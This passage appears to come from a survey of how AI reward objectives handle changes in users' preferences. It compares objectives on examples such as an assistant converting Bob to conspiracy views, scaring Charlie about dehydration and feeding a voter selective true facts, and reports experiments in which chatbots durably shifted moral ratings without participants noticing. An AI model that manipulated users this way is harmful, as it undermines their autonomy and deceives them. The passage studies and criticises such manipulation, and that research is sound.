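|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | converts him | leaves him alone | nudges her |
| Final reward | The person at the end | converts him | makes him a poet | nudges her |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | leaves him alone | makes him a poet | leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | leaves him alone | makes him a poet | leaves her alone |
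| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | leaves him alone | makes him a poet | leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | leaves her alone |

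They conclude that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The first four objectives and the myopic objective each make a mistake with Bob or Derek. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid those mistakes, but in most of the examples they do so by having the system do nothing.

Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished responses. It gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because it doesn't count objections they would have had earlier. Converting Bob is best under this objective even if the system has only one step.

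Privileged reward can produce the attractive combination of leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana. To get this result, the designer picks the original Bob and the energised Diana, making a separate moral judgement in each case. That is manageable for two examples but not for a platform that may affect people's hobbies, friendships, politics and travel plans in countless ways. Picking the right version also does not rule out influence. If the designer picks the ambitious Derek, the assistant still turns him into someone who hates writing poetry.

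The examples in this comparison are tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also describe their verdicts as judgements that readers may disagree with. They mark nudging Diana as hard to assess, since it could be paternalistic to disturb someone who wants to be left alone. Adding up a person's rewards over time also assumes that a loss to one version of that person can be weighed against a gain to another, which philosophers dispute.

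The comparison makes the designer's task look easier than it is, because it assumes the designer already knows what every version of a person would value and how the system's actions would change that person. The disagreements remain even with all this information, so better models of users would not remove them.

### A veto for every version of the person

ParetoUD first applies the unambiguous desirability (UD) rule from the section on penalties and constraints, rejecting any policy that some version of the person would rate below doing nothing. From the remaining policies, it picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

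Doing nothing always passes the first test, because it is exactly as good as itself. Often nothing else passes, because each version has a veto. In the tutoring example, let the completion rates stand for how much each version of the learner values a task, and let easy exercises count as doing nothing. The totals for three tasks are:

| | Three easy exercises | Three demanding lessons |
|---|---|---|
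| Value to the beginner | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Value to the skilled learner | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The skilled learner would gain 2.1 from the demanding lessons, and the beginner would lose only 0.6. The beginner's objection still rules out the lessons, however large the skilled learner's gain. Each additional version of themselves that a person could become adds another veto. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that the rule would often lead to inaction in real situations.

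Yet the rule can also permit influence that many people would reject. Charlie, from an earlier section, drinks too little water, and his assistant can make him drink more by frightening him about dehydration. ParetoUD allows this because each version of Charlie compares the two outcomes assuming his own level of anxiety in both, and each prefers drinking two units of water to one. The increase in anxiety therefore never counts against frightening him.

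Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People have no general theory of how to help someone whose wishes are changing, but they usually manage to help each other in acceptable ways. AI assistants might be able to do the same, even if no policy is best for every version of a person. They compare this with the problem of combining different people's preferences, where theorists have proved that no perfect method exists but societies still have to make decisions. They add that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

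The comparison with human helpers is encouraging but incomplete, because a human tutor cannot try thousands of approaches on millions of pupils and keep whichever scores best. Good intentions and ordinary social pressure also guide a tutor in cases that no rule covers. A system trained to maximise a score has neither unless its designers find a way to supply them.

### Protecting values but not knowledge

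An obvious fix is to treat a person's values as delicate and their knowledge as robust. The tutor then teaches because it gets credit for the learner's new skill, and the medical chatbot gets credit for correcting the belief about antibiotics. Carroll and colleagues also find it strange to model a change in someone's beliefs about the world as a change in what they fundamentally want.

However, a system that gets credit for changing beliefs can gain from false ones too. A health app rewarded when patients take their pills could exaggerate the danger of missing a dose. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint against this. For each belief $b$ that shapes a person's preferences, the expected factual error must not grow:

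$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{error}(b_{t+1})\right]\le\text{error}(b_t)$$

The constraint covers only factual mistakes, not moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited.

The more serious problem is that true information can change values, and the system chooses which truths to mention. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories shaped students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the mistakes changed those preferences. Most people would welcome that, but a chatbot could also tell an undecided voter ten true and damaging facts about one candidate and nothing about the other. The constraint would permit this because each of the voter's beliefs would become more accurate, even though the voter's politics would change. The repair works best for subjects such as arithmetic, where learning more has little effect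 on what a person values.

Experiments suggest that conversation can change both. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Many people would want a chatbot to do this for the converted Bob. Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could also change moral judgements.

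Their 53 participants rated the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating had changed as follows:

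| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The ratings of scenarios from the neutral conversations did not change significantly. However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer the same question again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, so this tendency could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The neutral scenarios are a weak check on this because their ratings started close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample was small and consisted of young adults recruited at one university.

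### Rewarding a measured result

A designer could instead reward the tutor for the learner's result on a final test. If skill is delicate, this has no effect by itself, because the path-specific score uses the test result of the default learner, who is still a beginner, and that result is the same for every plan.

To make the reward work, the designer has to permit one path through skill and cut another. Lessons may affect the reward through skill and the test, but not through skill and later completions. Suppose that only skilled learners pass and that a pass is worth $b$. One demanding lesson and two easy exercises then score

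$$0.3+0.5+0.5+b=1.3+b$$

compared with 1.5 for three easy exercises. The program therefore teaches if $b$ is more than 0.2. It gets credit for what the learner can do on the test but none for turning them into someone who completes more tasks.

The weakness of this repair is that it rewards the program for anything that raises the test result, including drilling the learner on likely questions. It also requires a test result that people agree is good. Nobody has such a test for political opinions or taste in music, which is why a designer would call them delicate.

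Therapy falls somewhere in between. Questionnaires measure mood, but a chatbot might raise a patient's score without improving their life, by persuading them to describe the same feelings more cheerfully. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people's stated preferences depended on how researchers asked, for example whether they asked people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

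Kanwal and Tran also suggest that in education, a human tutor may be a better baseline than no intervention. Suppose the default in the tutoring example is a human tutor who sets demanding lessons from the start, and the designer fixes this default at the beginning. The path-specific program then scores the second and third tasks as if the learner were already skilled, and it sets an easy exercise followed by two demanding lessons. The learner becomes skilled one lesson later than with the human tutor, but only because the program treats a beginner as someone who has already had a lesson.

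If the designer resets the default at every decision, even this accidental teaching disappears, because each decision starts from the real learner, who is still a beginner and more likely to complete an easy exercise. A better default can therefore change which hypothetical learner the program chooses exercises for, but it doesn't give the program an incentive to teach.

### Asking people how they want to change

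In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticise frozen preference models, penalties and path-specific objectives for ignoring what users think of a change. Some users are glad that a recommender changed their tastes. They argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

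They propose that systems learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also tell users what it has inferred they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, and let them correct it.

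This information is missing from the case of the user who wants to quit a habit. Their clicks favour betting videos, but their request shows that they want to stop watching them. A designer could let the system earn reward for weakening the habit, but not for strengthening it or for changing anything the user did not mention.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then, with the user's approval, their preferences. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could change them. One could combine their proposal with a path-specific objective that treats the user's wish to change as delicate and the habit itself as robust. The system would then gain nothing by making people wish for changes that suit it. It could still influence those wishes as a side effect, and the designer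 would have to measure the wish separately from the habit.

Asking for permission also requires predicting how an item will change this particular person, and current simulations of individuals make large errors. Asking afterwards is no more reliable, because people may not notice that they were influenced. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuading chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but this evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an attempt to persuade them and not mind it.

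Other recent work supports this. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites user research in which people saw some manipulative chatbot behaviours as ordinary help. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recommends that evaluations of personalised assistants measure how much people's decisions changed, rather than treat favourable opinions of the assistant as evidence that people kept their autonomy.

Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do while trying to improve someone's life. One limit is that the person should not end up seriously regretting how things went. By itself, this limit would allow the system to convert Bob, since the converted Bob has no regrets. Another limit therefore caps how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline.

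The cap makes it harder for a system to manufacture approval, but it also restricts large changes that people want. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where protecting a person's agency may require intervening. They have not tested the framework, and they leave the baselines, the limits and the ways of measuring change for later work.

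### Judging how a change came about

Another approach is to judge the process that changed someone's preferences instead of the preferences they ended up with. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible changes in preferences from manipulation, and draws attention to people's preferences about how their preferences change.

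Ammann's provisional criterion is self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it. Taking a language course that one chose and can leave at any time easily meets this criterion, while being gradually drawn into a new political movement by one's feed meets it less well, whatever the movement's merits.

This criterion can distinguish Diana from Bob, whereas comparing their numbers cannot. If Diana chose the personal trainer because she wanted to exercise more, and can switch off the nudges, she is directing the change. Bob did not ask for conspiracy content and would have refused it. The criterion also reveals a fault in the path-specific tutor. The tutor never manipulates anyone on purpose, but it unintentionally obstructs a legitimate change, because a learner who came to it to improve will not improve.

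However, being free to stop protects users little if the process removes their wish to stop. The converted Bob could close the app whenever he liked, but he may no longer want to. A designer might ask instead whether Bob would have stopped if he still held his original views, but that gives the original Bob the final say and brings back the problem of lock-in.

Some people also want to give up the freedom to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it leaves her in control but fails to provide the help she first asked for, whereas refusing would carry out the change she chose but take away her ability to stop it.
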